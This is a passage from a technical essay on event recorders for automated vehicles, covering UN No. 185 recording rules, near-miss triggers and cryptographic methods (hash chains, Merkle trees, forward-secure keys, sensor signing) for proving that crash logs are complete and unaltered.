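The time-series data include images. The draft that WP.29 discussed in March 2026 left blank the table field for whether manufacturers must record them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the working group on recorders agreed in April to enter "Mandatory" in that field, for an interval from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after. The correction to No. 185 has the same wording. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a May amendment to the draft of No. 185 inserted the word and removed the square brackets that had marked the recording paragraphs as unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists the data recording specifications among the points amended in the final June version.

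Seven seconds of recording before the trigger would have covered everything the Tempe software did about the woman, starting with the first radar return. At 130 km/h a car travels about 250 metres in that time, roughly the useful range of its sensors. Recording the seven seconds after the trigger is a much bigger change, because it would also capture what a car does after hitting someone.

Detected objects are the other part of the perception record. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a joint proposal of 4 February from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK on "detected objects" and the precision of the data. The working group approved definitions for detected objects at its session that month.

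The definition of a detected object matters here because systems differ in which objects they list. Autoware discards bounding boxes with low confidence scores, while the Ford in Philadelphia logged the stopped Hyundai even at a confidence of 0, and investigators learned a good deal from that entry. If a manufacturer may record only the objects its planner treated as relevant, the record will omit those the planner wrongly ignored.

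| Recorder | What starts a detailed record | Period covered | Evidence of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR under the amended US rule | A crash that changes the car's speed sharply | 20 s before | None |
| DSSAD under No. 157 | Nothing; it logs single occurrences | Single moments | An emergency flag, with no object |
| SAE J3197 logger | Thresholds set in the standard | 5 s before, up to 250 ms after | Sensor data |
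| DSSAD under No. 185 | A triggering event such as a collision | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after | Images and detected objects |

Rules on access to recorded data have taken longer to settle than rules on what must be recorded. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which anyone entitled to the data must be able to retrieve them through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or on a server. The car itself should display when the system was switched on and off, with restrictions on the exact times to protect personal data. That display would be of little use to an injured pedestrian, because it shows whether a person or the system was driving but not what the car detected. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

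### Images or object lists

Before the April correction, the governments and companies in the working group had argued for more than a year over what should count as the record of perception. The UK government wanted images, as did the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), which the Department for Transport had hired to help specify and justify the data, according to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. They argued that an image gives the ground truth, whereas an object list gives only the system's interpretation of it. If the system missed a pedestrian, the list would omit her too.

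The European Commission and Germany concentrated on object data. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists German comments on recording "objects" from March 2025, a Commission proposal on object-related data ten days later and a joint paper in May. An object list is useful for analysing many crashes because it gives distances and speeds directly, in a form that a computer can search, and shows how the system interpreted the scene. It is also small. An ITU group working on AI for driving had already specified a safety record built on perception outputs to save storage and bandwidth (ITU, 2022).

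Industry objected to the extra data on grounds of cost and proportionality. If a camera is assumed to save ten compressed images a second at 0.3 megabytes each, fourteen seconds take 42 megabytes, and eight cameras need 336. A list of 50 objects, assumed to take 40 bytes each and saved at the same rate, needs 0.28 megabytes for the same period, so the images take up 1,200 times as much room. Even so, 336 megabytes is a trivial amount to store for a single crash, even in memory protected to survive one. It becomes a burden only if the car has to store many events and keep them for months.

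The Philadelphia crash is a strong argument for keeping both the camera image and the log. The image showed the Hyundai while the log recorded "No vehicle", and an investigator would need both to establish that perception had failed. An investigator with only the log could believe that the road was clear, and one with only the image couldn't tell whether the system had missed the car or had detected it and failed to brake.

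Calling a camera image "ground truth" overstates its reliability, however. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward video. At night, in fog or in glare, a camera may be the worst sensor on the car. Images are good evidence for the signal claim when the camera was the sensor that mattered, but a hazard's absence from an image is weak evidence that no signal existed.

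To support the claim that the machine recognised a danger, a record needs the predicted path or the planner's reason for braking, as well as an image and an object list. An end-to-end system may have no object list to record. This is partly why Japan asked the working group to look at such systems separately, in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October 2026.

The two camps ended up with both images and data on detected objects. The UK backed the February proposal on detected objects, and two months later the group made images mandatory. This was probably the right result, because a list of detected objects doesn't show what the software missed, as the UK argued, and the supporters of object data were right that an image doesn't show what the software did with it.

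### The car that leaves no record

Both kinds of data are stored only when an event triggers a recording. TRL illustrates the problem with a motorway case in which a cautious automated vehicle leaves no record because nothing triggers one.

Suppose, for example, that a car is driving itself at 110 km/h and its software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. The car brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds and slows to 67 km/h. The driver of a van behind swerves and hits the barrier. The automated car loses less than 2 km/h in any 150 milliseconds, which is too little to trigger its EDR. Its braking stays below the 5 m/s² that counts as an emergency manoeuvre under No. 157. Nothing has touched the car, so it detects no collision. The images of the shadow and the software's record of it as an obstacle stay in temporary memory for a few seconds until newer data replace them. The police find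 a damaged van and cannot check its driver's claim that the car in front braked for nothing.

The lack of evidence matters just as much when the car was right. If there had been a mattress on the road, the same gentle braking would have been good driving, but the maker couldn't have shown that either, because a recorder triggered by collisions keeps only a sample of the system's failures and discards the rest of its perception data.

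The UK raised near misses in a paper of January 2025. Later that year the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, or TTC. If $d$ is the distance to another object and $\dot d$ the rate at which that distance changes, which is negative while the gap closes, then

$$\text{TTC} = -\frac{d}{\dot d}$$

The recorder would store its data whenever the time to collision (TTC) fell below some limit. One difficulty is how to measure the distance between vehicles. The Commission's papers include a "Euclidean" version, which would use the straight line between them. On an ordinary two-lane road, two cars approaching each other at 80 km/h each have a straight-line TTC of 1.1 seconds when they are 50 metres apart, even though they then pass in their own lanes. Normal traffic would therefore trigger such a recorder repeatedly.

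The Commission also proposed a "predicted" version. If this uses the paths that the software expects objects to take, it would ignore the oncoming car, but it would also repeat the software's mistakes. In Tempe, the system predicted until 1.5 seconds before impact that the woman would stay out of the car's way, so a trigger based on its predictions would not have fired before then. If she had stepped back at the last moment, the car might have recorded very little of the near miss.

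Both versions have a worse problem, because a car can calculate a TTC only for an object it has detected. The Ford in Philadelphia had no vehicle in its log, so it had nothing to measure the distance to. If its driver had looked up and swerved in time, neither version would have fired. A trigger that relies on perception will tend to skip the near misses in which perception failed completely, which are the most valuable ones to a safety investigator. Hard steering, a driver's sudden intervention or a second sensor that the driving software does not control would be a better trigger for those.

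OICA and CLEPA set out their position on the TTC idea in October 2025, and SAE commented on the thresholds a month later. The working group left near misses for a second phase. According to its March 2026 notes in GlobalAutoRegs, members still had to clarify the concept and what it would contribute to safety.

Lorry recorders can trigger on a sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop or the activation of a safety system. The trade bodies OICA and CLEPA, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), call all of these unreliable signs of a crash. They add that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to keep the data for several months. They have a point about memory, because at the assumed 336 megabytes per event, ten triggers a day for six months would fill about 600 gigabytes. But a crash trigger is hard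 to do without, and the threshold for a car's EDR would miss some lorry crashes. A 40-tonne lorry that hits a parked car at 80 km/h loses only about 3 km/h, well short of that threshold.

Commission figures dated October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. The figures come from SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, time to collision (TTC) scored 0.832 and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, TTC would rank the crash as more dangerous about 83 times in 100.

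That is fairly good for monitoring a fleet but rather poor for a trigger, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. A trigger that misfired in one minute out of a hundred would go off by mistake about every 100 minutes. The SHRP2 drivers were also human, and an automated car that keeps longer gaps would need different limits. It seems more promising to store a small object list for many possible near misses and full images for only a few, which would take little storage, given the numbers above.

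One working group used to cover both the EDR and the DSSAD. In May 2026 its members agreed that work on the DSSAD should continue under the group that writes the automated driving rules. A new group for EDRs was due to hold its first session on 30 November 2026. Its proposed tasks include more sensitive triggers, data that survive a fire after a crash, and an EDR for automated vehicles.

### China's standard

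China's mandatory DSSAD standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the UN had finished its text. SAE had sent comments on China's specifications to the UN subgroup in June 2022. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the Chinese delegate described a national regulation on automated driving that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A carmaker that sells in both China and Europe will therefore have to satisfy two sets of recording rules.

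### Robots, ships and drones

A care-home robot can hand someone the wrong cup or fail to detect that a resident has fallen, without any collision that an accelerometer would detect. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, who works on responsible computing, proposed a recorder for such machines. They modeled it on the aircraft flight recorder and argued that every robot should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why it caused an accident.

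Continuous recording solves the problem of the motorway case because nobody has to foresee the right trigger. It is also easier for a slow robot in one building than for a car with eight cameras. However, it intrudes on the privacy of people near the machine. A care robot that records all day also records residents washing and dressing, and somebody has to decide who may see the recordings. The proposal also leaves open how much of the machine's internal state is enough to record. For example, a robot that logs "path blocked" has recorded a reason for stopping, but not what it identified as the obstacle.

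International rules require passenger ships on international voyages, and most cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above, to carry a voyage data recorder, which records continuously. Recorders fitted since 2014 keep at least 48 hours of data in protected capsules and 30 days in separate storage on board. One of the capsules floats free if the ship sinks. The recorders save position, speed, heading, rudder and engine orders, voices on the bridge, AIS signals from other ships and the radar display.

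The radar picture is a useful precedent for cars. It preserves what the officers had in front of them, and the bridge microphones often record how they interpreted it, so an investigator gets something like the image and the object list together. An autonomous ship has no conversation on the bridge. If the Royal Navy vessel in the Solent had carried such a recorder, the AIS data would have shown a contact moving at 100 knots, and the vessel's speed data would have shown that it stopped. Only the software's own records could have shown that it had mistaken a helicopter for a very fast ship.

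Most small drones have no protected recorder. Their autopilots write a flight log to a memory card, commonly from when the motors are armed until they are disarmed. The log includes the drone's attitude, position, battery state and motor commands, and is very good for working out why a drone crashed. But obstacle avoidance often runs on a separate computer with its own cameras. If nobody set that computer to save its images, the log of a drone that swerved into a tree will include the swerve in detail but not what the drone was avoiding.

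## Showing that a record is complete, in order and unaltered

Suppose the car in the late run saved its lidar frames, ten per second, and the maker has the only copy. If someone at the maker deletes the first ten frames, the lost second disappears from the log. An investigator couldn't detect the deletion in an ordinary file. A tamper-evident log can't prevent it, but would reveal it.

### Building the log

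The car first computes a hash of every frame, detection and command and stores the hashes in a list. The list reveals accidental damage, but anyone who deletes frames can also delete their hashes.

So the car chains the entries. It computes each new hash from the new record and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function. Each hash depends on every earlier record, so removing the ten frames changes all the hashes that follow, up to the latest one, called the head. To hide the deletion, a forger has to recompute the rest of the chain. A computer can do that quickly, so the chain can be trusted only as far as its head can.

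Next, the car signs the head with a secret key. This prevents a garage or a rival's expert who has handled the file but doesn't have the key from changing the record undetected. The signature doesn't protect against a maker that holds the key, because the maker can sign a rewritten head.

The last step guards against tampering by the maker. The car sends the signed head to an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer, which notes when it arrived. To rewrite the history undetected after that, the maker would need different records that produce the same head, and nobody knows how to find such records for SHA-256.

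How often the car sends a head matters a great deal. The late run lasts 2.34 seconds from the first frame to the impact. If the car sends one head a minute, the whole accident will probably fall between two of them, and the maker can rewrite it before the next is due. One head a second, with a 64-byte signature on each, comes to about 8 megabytes a day. At least one of those heads would leave the car before it had detected the pedestrian, when nobody yet had a reason to lie. (In a tunnel without a mobile signal the heads have to wait, and the maker's opportunity lasts longer.)

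The records themselves stay in the car because few cars could upload them. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) gives data rates of 20 to 40 megabytes a second for cameras and 10 to 70 for lidar, and the upper figures add up to almost 400 gigabytes an hour. Any connected car can upload a 32-byte hash, but the recorder still has to keep the frames that matter.

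### One record out of a million

To check a single frame against the head of a chain, an investigator has to recompute every link from that frame onwards, and so needs all the later records. Most of those records will show people and places unrelated to the case.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The car hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. With 1,048,576 records, about 29 hours of entries at ten a second, this takes 20 rounds of pairing, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. To prove that a frame is among them, the maker provides the frame and the 20 hashes paired with its branch, one per round. The investigator hashes the frame, combines the result with each of the 20 hashes in order, hashing each time, and compares the final hash with the root that the outside party holds. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

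Hashing keeps the other records private unless their values are easy to guess, as Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. If a record contains only the word "pedestrian" or "vehicle", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the record's hash. Adding a random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

A membership proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the maker has handed over every relevant record. Someone who wants to know when the car first detected the pedestrian therefore has to ask for all the detections in the period, in unbroken sequence.

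### When someone steals the key

After a crash, the car may sit in a yard for months, and anyone with access to it can try to extract the signing key. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026), a security developer, roughly estimates that extracting a key from a TPM, a common type of protected key chip, probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If that is close, a company facing a claim over a death could afford it.

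Forward security protects the entries that the car made before the theft. In a simple version, the car computes a check code for each record with a key that it uses only once. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

A hash function is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If each key is the hash of the one before it, a thief who obtains key 5,000 can compute key 5,001 and forge later entries, but cannot recover key 4,999 to alter earlier ones. Beshane cites a design for this that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999.

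Whoever keeps the first key, $k_0$, to check the codes later can forge the entire log. If the maker keeps it, forward security protects the maker from thieves, but the injured person has no protection if the maker forges the log. An outside party should hold the key, ideally the one that receives the heads. The method also assumes that the car erases its old keys, and it doesn't prevent a thief from deleting entries.

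### Proving that detection came before the command

Entries in a chain show the order in which the car wrote them, which may differ from the order of the events. A program could hold a detection and a brake command in memory and write them in either order a moment later. The log can show that the detection came before the command only if something outside the log depends on that order.

One solution is to commit the perception record before the car sends the brake command. The planner puts the record's hash into the command, and the brake controller stores the hash in its own memory and rejects any command without one. Nobody can compute the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet, so if the stored hash matches the perception record, the record existed before the brakes went on, even if the timestamps are wrong.

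The hash should cover the list of objects the planner used to choose the command. Otherwise, if the planner collected its list before the car detected the pedestrian, the car could still attach the detection to the command just before issuing it. The record would correctly show that the detection came before the command, even though it played no part in the choice.

Timestamps are a weaker substitute. If the perception computer's clock can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_1$ and the brake controller's by up to $\varepsilon_2$, their stamps establish the order only when the gap between the events satisfies

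$$\text{gap} > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

Detection and command are 0.18 seconds apart, so two equally accurate clocks must each be within 0.09 seconds of the true time to keep the entries in order. Larger errors can reverse the entries, or make a machine that acted before detecting the hazard appear to have detected it first. If each clock is wrong by up to 0.10 seconds, a command issued 0.1 seconds before the detection could appear in the log 0.1 seconds after it.

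An autonomous car has many computers, each with its own clock. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes such a vehicle as a distributed system, in which one camera may already see a pedestrian while another does not. Each computer can keep its own hash chain, attach its latest hash to every message it sends, and add the hashes it receives to its own chain. A detection that one computer sent and another received then has a fixed place in both chains, even if the clocks disagree.

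The order of events alone would not reveal the one-second delay in the late run. An investigator could measure it with a clock, and errors of 0.09 seconds would be too small to hide it. Counting frames would also work. If the lidar numbers its sweeps and makes ten a second, a gap of ten sweeps between the first frame that shows the pedestrian and the frame that produced the detection amounts to one second.

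### What the hashes miss

A chain protects only the entries it contains. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) describe this limit in their own software, which filters what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen. Its chained audit list detects changes to the entries it retains, but does not prove that the list is complete, that a crash lost nothing, or that nobody cut off the end.

A hash chain cannot reveal an entry that the car never wrote. If the recording software skips a frame, the chain links the frame before it to the frame after it, and every hash is correct. Numbering the sweeps also helps here, provided that the lidar assigns the numbers and not the recorder, because the record will then jump from frame 4,111 to frame 4,113. An undetected pedestrian leaves no such gap because the car has no detection to number, so only the frame can show that the pedestrian was missed.

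Entries missing from the end of a log are harder to detect than entries missing from the middle. If someone removes the last 50 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. The most recent head held by the outside party limits how much can be removed, because the maker has to produce at least the entries that lead up to it. Entries after that head are unprotected, and disputes about a collision usually concern the last second. A log that ends early may also have an innocent explanation, since an impact that cuts the power has the same effect. The car could write an entry every tenth of a second, whether or not anything has happened, so that the log would at least show when the entries stopped.

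An entry can be false even if the key that signed it has not been compromised. If the software wrongly places a pedestrian in the next lane, or someone feeds the lidar a false signal, the car hashes, chains and signs the error just as it would a correct entry.

### When an entry counts as stored

When software writes a record, it usually places it in working memory first, and the operating system copies it to permanent storage a little later. If the power fails before the record is copied, the record is lost, even if the car has already braked because of it.

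Beshane built a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, to address this problem. It guards requests to an AI system and is not designed for vehicles. The program applies a rule to each request, gives the decision a sequence number, appends a record to a log and returns a signed receipt. One field of the receipt shows whether the record is durable, meaning that the computer has confirmed the write to permanent storage. The user chooses between a fast "buffered" mode, whose receipts mark the record as not yet durable, and two modes that wait for confirmation, "data sync" and "full sync".

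If a write fails, the program stops instead of moving on to the next number, because a gap in the numbering would look the same as a deleted record. After a restart, it discards a half-written final record but rejects the log if any complete record is damaged or any number is missing. A separate process groups the records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and signs a statement that includes the hash of the previous batch's statement, linking the batches in a chain.

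Beshane timed the program on an Apple M4 Pro processor, with 20 runs of 1,000 requests for each combination of settings. The results below are for four simultaneous workers and requests of 2,048 bytes. The last column shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h travels during the median delay.

| Mode | Median delay | Slowest 1% take at least | Records per second | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
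| Rule only, no record | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 | 0.01 mm |
| Buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 | 2 mm |
| Data sync | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 | 22 cm |
| Full sync | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 | 22 cm |

Recording takes more than a hundred times longer when the program waits for storage, but most of the 16 milliseconds is spent queueing. The program writes one record at a time to keep them in order, so the median delay rises from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight, while the total stays near 243 records a second. A car that saved one record per planning cycle, ten times a second, would be closer to the 4-millisecond case, and would travel about 6 centimetres during the delay. In the prompt run the car stopped 9.3 metres short of the pedestrian, so it would still have stopped well short with this delay added.

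However, the table's results can't be applied directly to cars. The table gives median delays, but a brake designer needs the worst-case delay, and a car's storage chip may be much slower than a new Apple computer's.

 

Write delays are also less of a problem for a vehicle than the table suggests, because a record is at risk only if the power fails within milliseconds of the write, and collisions seldom come that soon after the relevant decision. In the late run, 1.22 seconds pass between detection and impact. Even in Tempe, the software made its last plan 0.2 seconds before impact, several times longer than the slowest typical write in the table. A car could therefore brake at once on a buffered record and confirm the storage while the brakes take effect. A power failure would then erase only the last few hundredths of a second of the record. This approach is sound as long as the receipts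 don't describe unconfirmed entries as durable.

Sealing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one membership proof took 4 microseconds. Reopening, checking and sorting a log of that size after a restart took just under a second. Beshane states that the program cannot prove that the rule or a model ran correctly, does not check the timestamps and model names it receives from the caller, and cannot detect someone replacing the whole log with an older valid copy. An earlier RuntimeGuard paper had promised zero-knowledge proofs and speeds that its released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane removed the proof component from the new version because it was unrelated to the decisions.

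### What a blockchain adds

Beshane's program has another weakness, shared by every log with a single signer. The signer can keep two versions, both correctly chained and signed, and show one to the insurer and the other to the police. The recipients will find out only if they compare heads.

A blockchain is a chained log that many parties hold. They follow a rule for agreeing on the next block of entries, which is meant to leave only one version of the log. Bitcoin's rule takes about ten minutes per block. Guo, Meamari and Shen (2018) propose a faster rule in *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles*. After a collision, the cars involved send a short-range radio request to nearby vehicles, which act as witnesses. The witnesses and the crashed cars broadcast their locations, times, recorder data and hashes over the mobile network. Other vehicles served by the same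 mobile mast, chosen partly by reputation, check the data against the hashes. Once enough of these verifiers have signed, for example three out of four, the leading verifier creates a block and sends it to the motor vehicle department for permanent storage.

The witnesses are the best part of the scheme. If a crashed car reports 20 mph and three cars nearby measured it going faster, an investigator has evidence of a false report that hashing could not provide. But the witnesses could sign their data and send them straight to the government department that keeps the final record. The verifiers were not at the scene and check only that each message matches the hash its sender computed, so a false message with a matching hash will pass. And because the department keeps the final record, the scheme still relies on the kind of central authority it set out to avoid.

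The scheme proposed by Guo and colleagues also depends on other vehicles being nearby. They acknowledge that without witnesses, the block will contain only the crashed cars' own data, and that with neither witnesses nor verifiers, there will be no block. Cooper and Levy note that no other cars were on the road in the Tempe crash. A pedestrian carries no recorder, so the only data in the block would have come from Uber's car. Guo and colleagues left testing on real equipment for later work.

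For vehicles, keeping several independent copies provides nearly all the benefit of a blockchain. A plain signed log can do this by sending its heads every second to the maker, an insurer and a regulator, who can compare their copies to detect a second version of the log. The heads also protect the record of the seconds before a crash, whereas Guo's vehicles start to share data only afterwards. A blockchain's complexity would be justified where the parties cannot agree on anyone to hold the heads, or where participants constantly join and leave. Neither is true of a car with a registered owner, a licensed maker and a compulsory insurer.

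### Logging and driving on the same computer

Cooper and Levy argue that a car can't record everything. NHTSA had asked for "all information relevant to the event", but logging takes computing resources that the car would otherwise use to control its movements, so a more complete log may make the car slower to react. They conclude that regulators need specific standards for what to log and how, since no one can determine fault from a log with unknown omissions.

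They give no measurements, and the computing load depends heavily on what the car logs. For small records it looks negligible. At the buffered rate in Beshane's test, 100 entries a second would use less than 0.4% of the program's capacity. Raw sensor data would add much more. If we assume that one processor core can hash 500 megabytes a second, the 110 megabytes from Alhabib and Yadav's upper figures would take up 22% of its capacity, not counting the work of storing the data. A separate recording computer, or a sensor that hashes its own frames, would take most of that load off the driving computer.

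Time spent waiting for the log may be a bigger danger than time spent computing. In Beshane's test, the delay grew eightfold as the number of workers rose from one to eight, because they all queued for the same log. A planner that has to wait behind the camera software could miss its deadline even while the processor is nearly idle. This is a reason to give the planner's records a separate queue.

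### Signatures that have to last

A lawsuit over a crash can run for years, and the chip that holds the car's signing key will be older than the lawsuit. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that equipment bought today may still be in use in twenty years. A signature has to remain hard to forge for that whole time.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, US agencies had said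 that such discoveries affect some systems now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The joint statement doesn't mention stored logs, signatures or hash functions, so it gives nobody grounds to reject a particular log. Specialists have tried to infer more from an advisory the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. These include P-256, which many key chips use, and Ed25519, which signs the receipts in Beshane's program. The advisory tells operators to look for both but does not flag RSA, an older method.

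Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA, so the new list might look the same even without a new attack. But Garrett's observation that the advisory tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems supports Valsorda's view, since RSA of that size is usually rated weaker than P-256. Tolerating it would be odd if nothing had happened to P-256, but this is an inference from the advisory's wording, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

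If Valsorda is right and forging signatures becomes practical, someone could rewrite a log from 2024, sign the new head with the old date, and produce a signature that looks valid. The signature alone would not expose the forgery, but a regulator who has held the original head since 2024 could see that the new one doesn't match. That comparison depends on the hash function and the regulator's records, not the car's signature. The forward-secure check codes described above don't depend on the signature either, since they need only a hash function and a secret first key.

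The holder of the heads can also renew them by using a newer method to sign each head again, together with the date it arrived. One new signature on a Merkle root covers a million records, so renewal takes little computation. The renewal must happen before forgeries become possible. Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't tell how long that leaves, so it would be sensible to start now. Renewal can't protect encrypted video that was copied in transit, because whoever copied it may be able to decrypt it later.

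The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Its signatures take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, which is another reason to sign heads rather than every record. A post-quantum design does not guarantee security. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, although no system in use depended on HAWK. After assessing Anthropic's recent published results, NIST (2026) remains confident in its own post-quantum standards and urges organisations to speed up the move to them.

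Cars already on the road may be unable to switch. Garrett reports that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. A car with a similar chip could move to RSA, which signs more slowly, but not to ML-DSA. The regulator or insurer can still add a modern signature to the heads it receives, but it can't be certain that a head signed with a weakened key came from the car.

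## Showing that real sensor data went through the stated model

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the car writes into it, including frames that none of the car's sensors produced. Anyone who relies on the log therefore also needs evidence that the frames came from the stated sensor at the stated time (the source claim) and that the stated version of the perception model produced the logged output from those frames (the computation claim).

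Either the sensor data or the model can be wrong while the other is right. Uber was open about rerunning the Tempe crash data on newer software, but a less honest company could present the result of such a rerun as the car's original output, even though every frame in the record was genuine. The right model could also run correctly on frames from the previous week.

### Signing inside the sensor

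The best place to sign a frame is inside the sensor, before any other computer can change it. A lidar with a key in a protected chip hashes each sweep together with the lidar's serial number, the sweep number and the time, then signs the hash. The manufacturer issues a certificate linking the public key to that serial number. If another computer later moves a point or inserts a sweep, the signature check fails.

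The proof also depends on what the sensor signs. If a sensor sends and signs only a list of objects, an investigator can't examine the echoes behind it. If a camera signs uncompressed pixels but the recorder keeps a compressed copy, the copy won't match the signature. Signing the compressed copy fixes the mismatch, but the perception model probably worked from the uncompressed pixels, so an auditor who reruns the model on the saved images gives it slightly different input. The simplest remedy is to keep the uncompressed frames for the few seconds around a triggering event.

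A 2025 case from ordinary photography is a warning. Nikon revoked the certificates behind its signed photographs after a user showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture from another camera. A function for combining exposures had let outside data reach the signing step, without the user stealing the key.

A frame's time needs separate evidence, because a sensor's clock can be wrong. In *Hermes' Seal*, a design for proofs about vehicle perception, Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever controls a signing key can also sign messages in advance with future timestamps. They mention a challenge from the verifier as one remedy. Suppose a regulator sends the car a fresh random number every second, and the lidar includes the latest one in each signed hash. Nobody could have signed the frame before that number existed, and the frame must have existed by the time the next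 head of the log reaches the regulator. Together, the random number and the log head fix the frame's time to within a second or two, even if the car's clocks are wrong.

### Secure start-up

A signature from a sensor or computer is only as trustworthy as the software that requested it. When the car's computer powers up, a small program in read-only memory checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. This keeps out software that the maker never signed, but it doesn't show which of the maker's versions is running.

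To help show that the stated model ran, the computer also measures each program as it loads, which means hashing it and chaining the hashes as the log does. The last hash is a fingerprint of everything the computer measured, in order, and a protected chip can sign it. The weights of a perception model often sit in a separate file that loads later. Unless the computer measures that file too, the maker could swap in a different network without changing the fingerprint.

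An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip needs a counter that prevents the computer from going back to it. The measurement describes the software only at the moment of loading, so the fingerprint doesn't change if an intruder alters the program in memory an hour later.

### Checks across sensors

A signature shows which lidar made a sweep but not where the lidar was. Somebody could unbolt it, set it up in a car park and collect validly signed sweeps of an empty road. Other sensors make this harder to hide. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between sweeps, so lamp posts and walls should shift by 1.4 metres in the lidar data. If the wheel sensors report 50 km/h and the walls stand still, the sweeps came from somewhere else. A pedestrian in the lidar data should also usually produce a radar return and some pixels in the right part of the camera image.

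Saruwatari (2026), in *The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI*, lists the checks a machine should make before counting another machine's observation as evidence. A record has to be recent enough, have a known uncertainty, and come from an acceptable source whose sensor calibration hasn't been withdrawn. Records that contradict a claim have to pass the same tests as records that support it, so an expired image of an obstacle can't count against a fresh image of a clear aisle. This is sensible for a warehouse, but an investigator should also keep the rejected records, because a badly calibrated camera can still be the only one that recorded the pedestrian. Saruwatari tested the logic on a synthetic model with no real sensors, and says passing the checks establishes "compliance with the declared contract rather than physical truth".

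### Three ways to show which model ran

Trusted hardware is the fastest way to support the computation claim. A protected area of the processor loads the model, hashes it, runs it on a signed frame, and signs a statement containing the model's hash, the frame's hash and the output. A verifier compares the model's hash with a public list of approved versions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the verifier then has to trust the chip's vendor and how it built the protected area. The protected area must also include the chip that runs the neural network. If only the main processor is protected and the network runs on a separate graphics processor, the signed statement covers very little of the computation. And since the car's owner or maker has physical access to the chip, how hard it is to extract a key matters here just as it does for the log.

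Recomputation needs no special hardware in the car. An auditor obtains the saved frames and the model, checks both against hashes in the log, runs the model again and compares the outputs. The rerun takes about as long as the original run. The auditor has to see the model's weights, which makers regard as trade secrets, but a court or regulator can require access under a confidentiality order.

An auditor who reruns the model on the same sensor data may not get exactly the same answer. Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Solberg (2026) says in *Sable* that results change with the program, the grouping of inputs and the order in which a processor adds. The differences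 are usually tiny, but Autoware discards any box that scores below 0.35. If the car computed 0.3499 for the pedestrian and the auditor's machine computes 0.3501, she appears only in the auditor's list of objects.

A maker can avoid this by using whole numbers throughout or by fixing the order of every operation. Otherwise the auditor has to accept small differences and treat a score near the threshold as undecided. The tracker's output depends on earlier frames, so the auditor also needs either its saved state or enough earlier frames to rebuild that state.

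If two auditors disagree, a judge can settle the dispute by recomputing only the first layer where their results differ. To find it, the auditors compare hashes of their results halfway through the network, then halfway through the part where the first difference must lie, and so on. For a network with 100 layers, this takes seven comparisons. Xia and colleagues note that such schemes need just one honest party among those who run the model.

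The remaining method is a zero-knowledge proof. The maker first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. For each output $y$ that the model $F$ computes from a frame $x$ with weights $W$, the car or the maker then produces a proof that

$$y = F(W, x)$$
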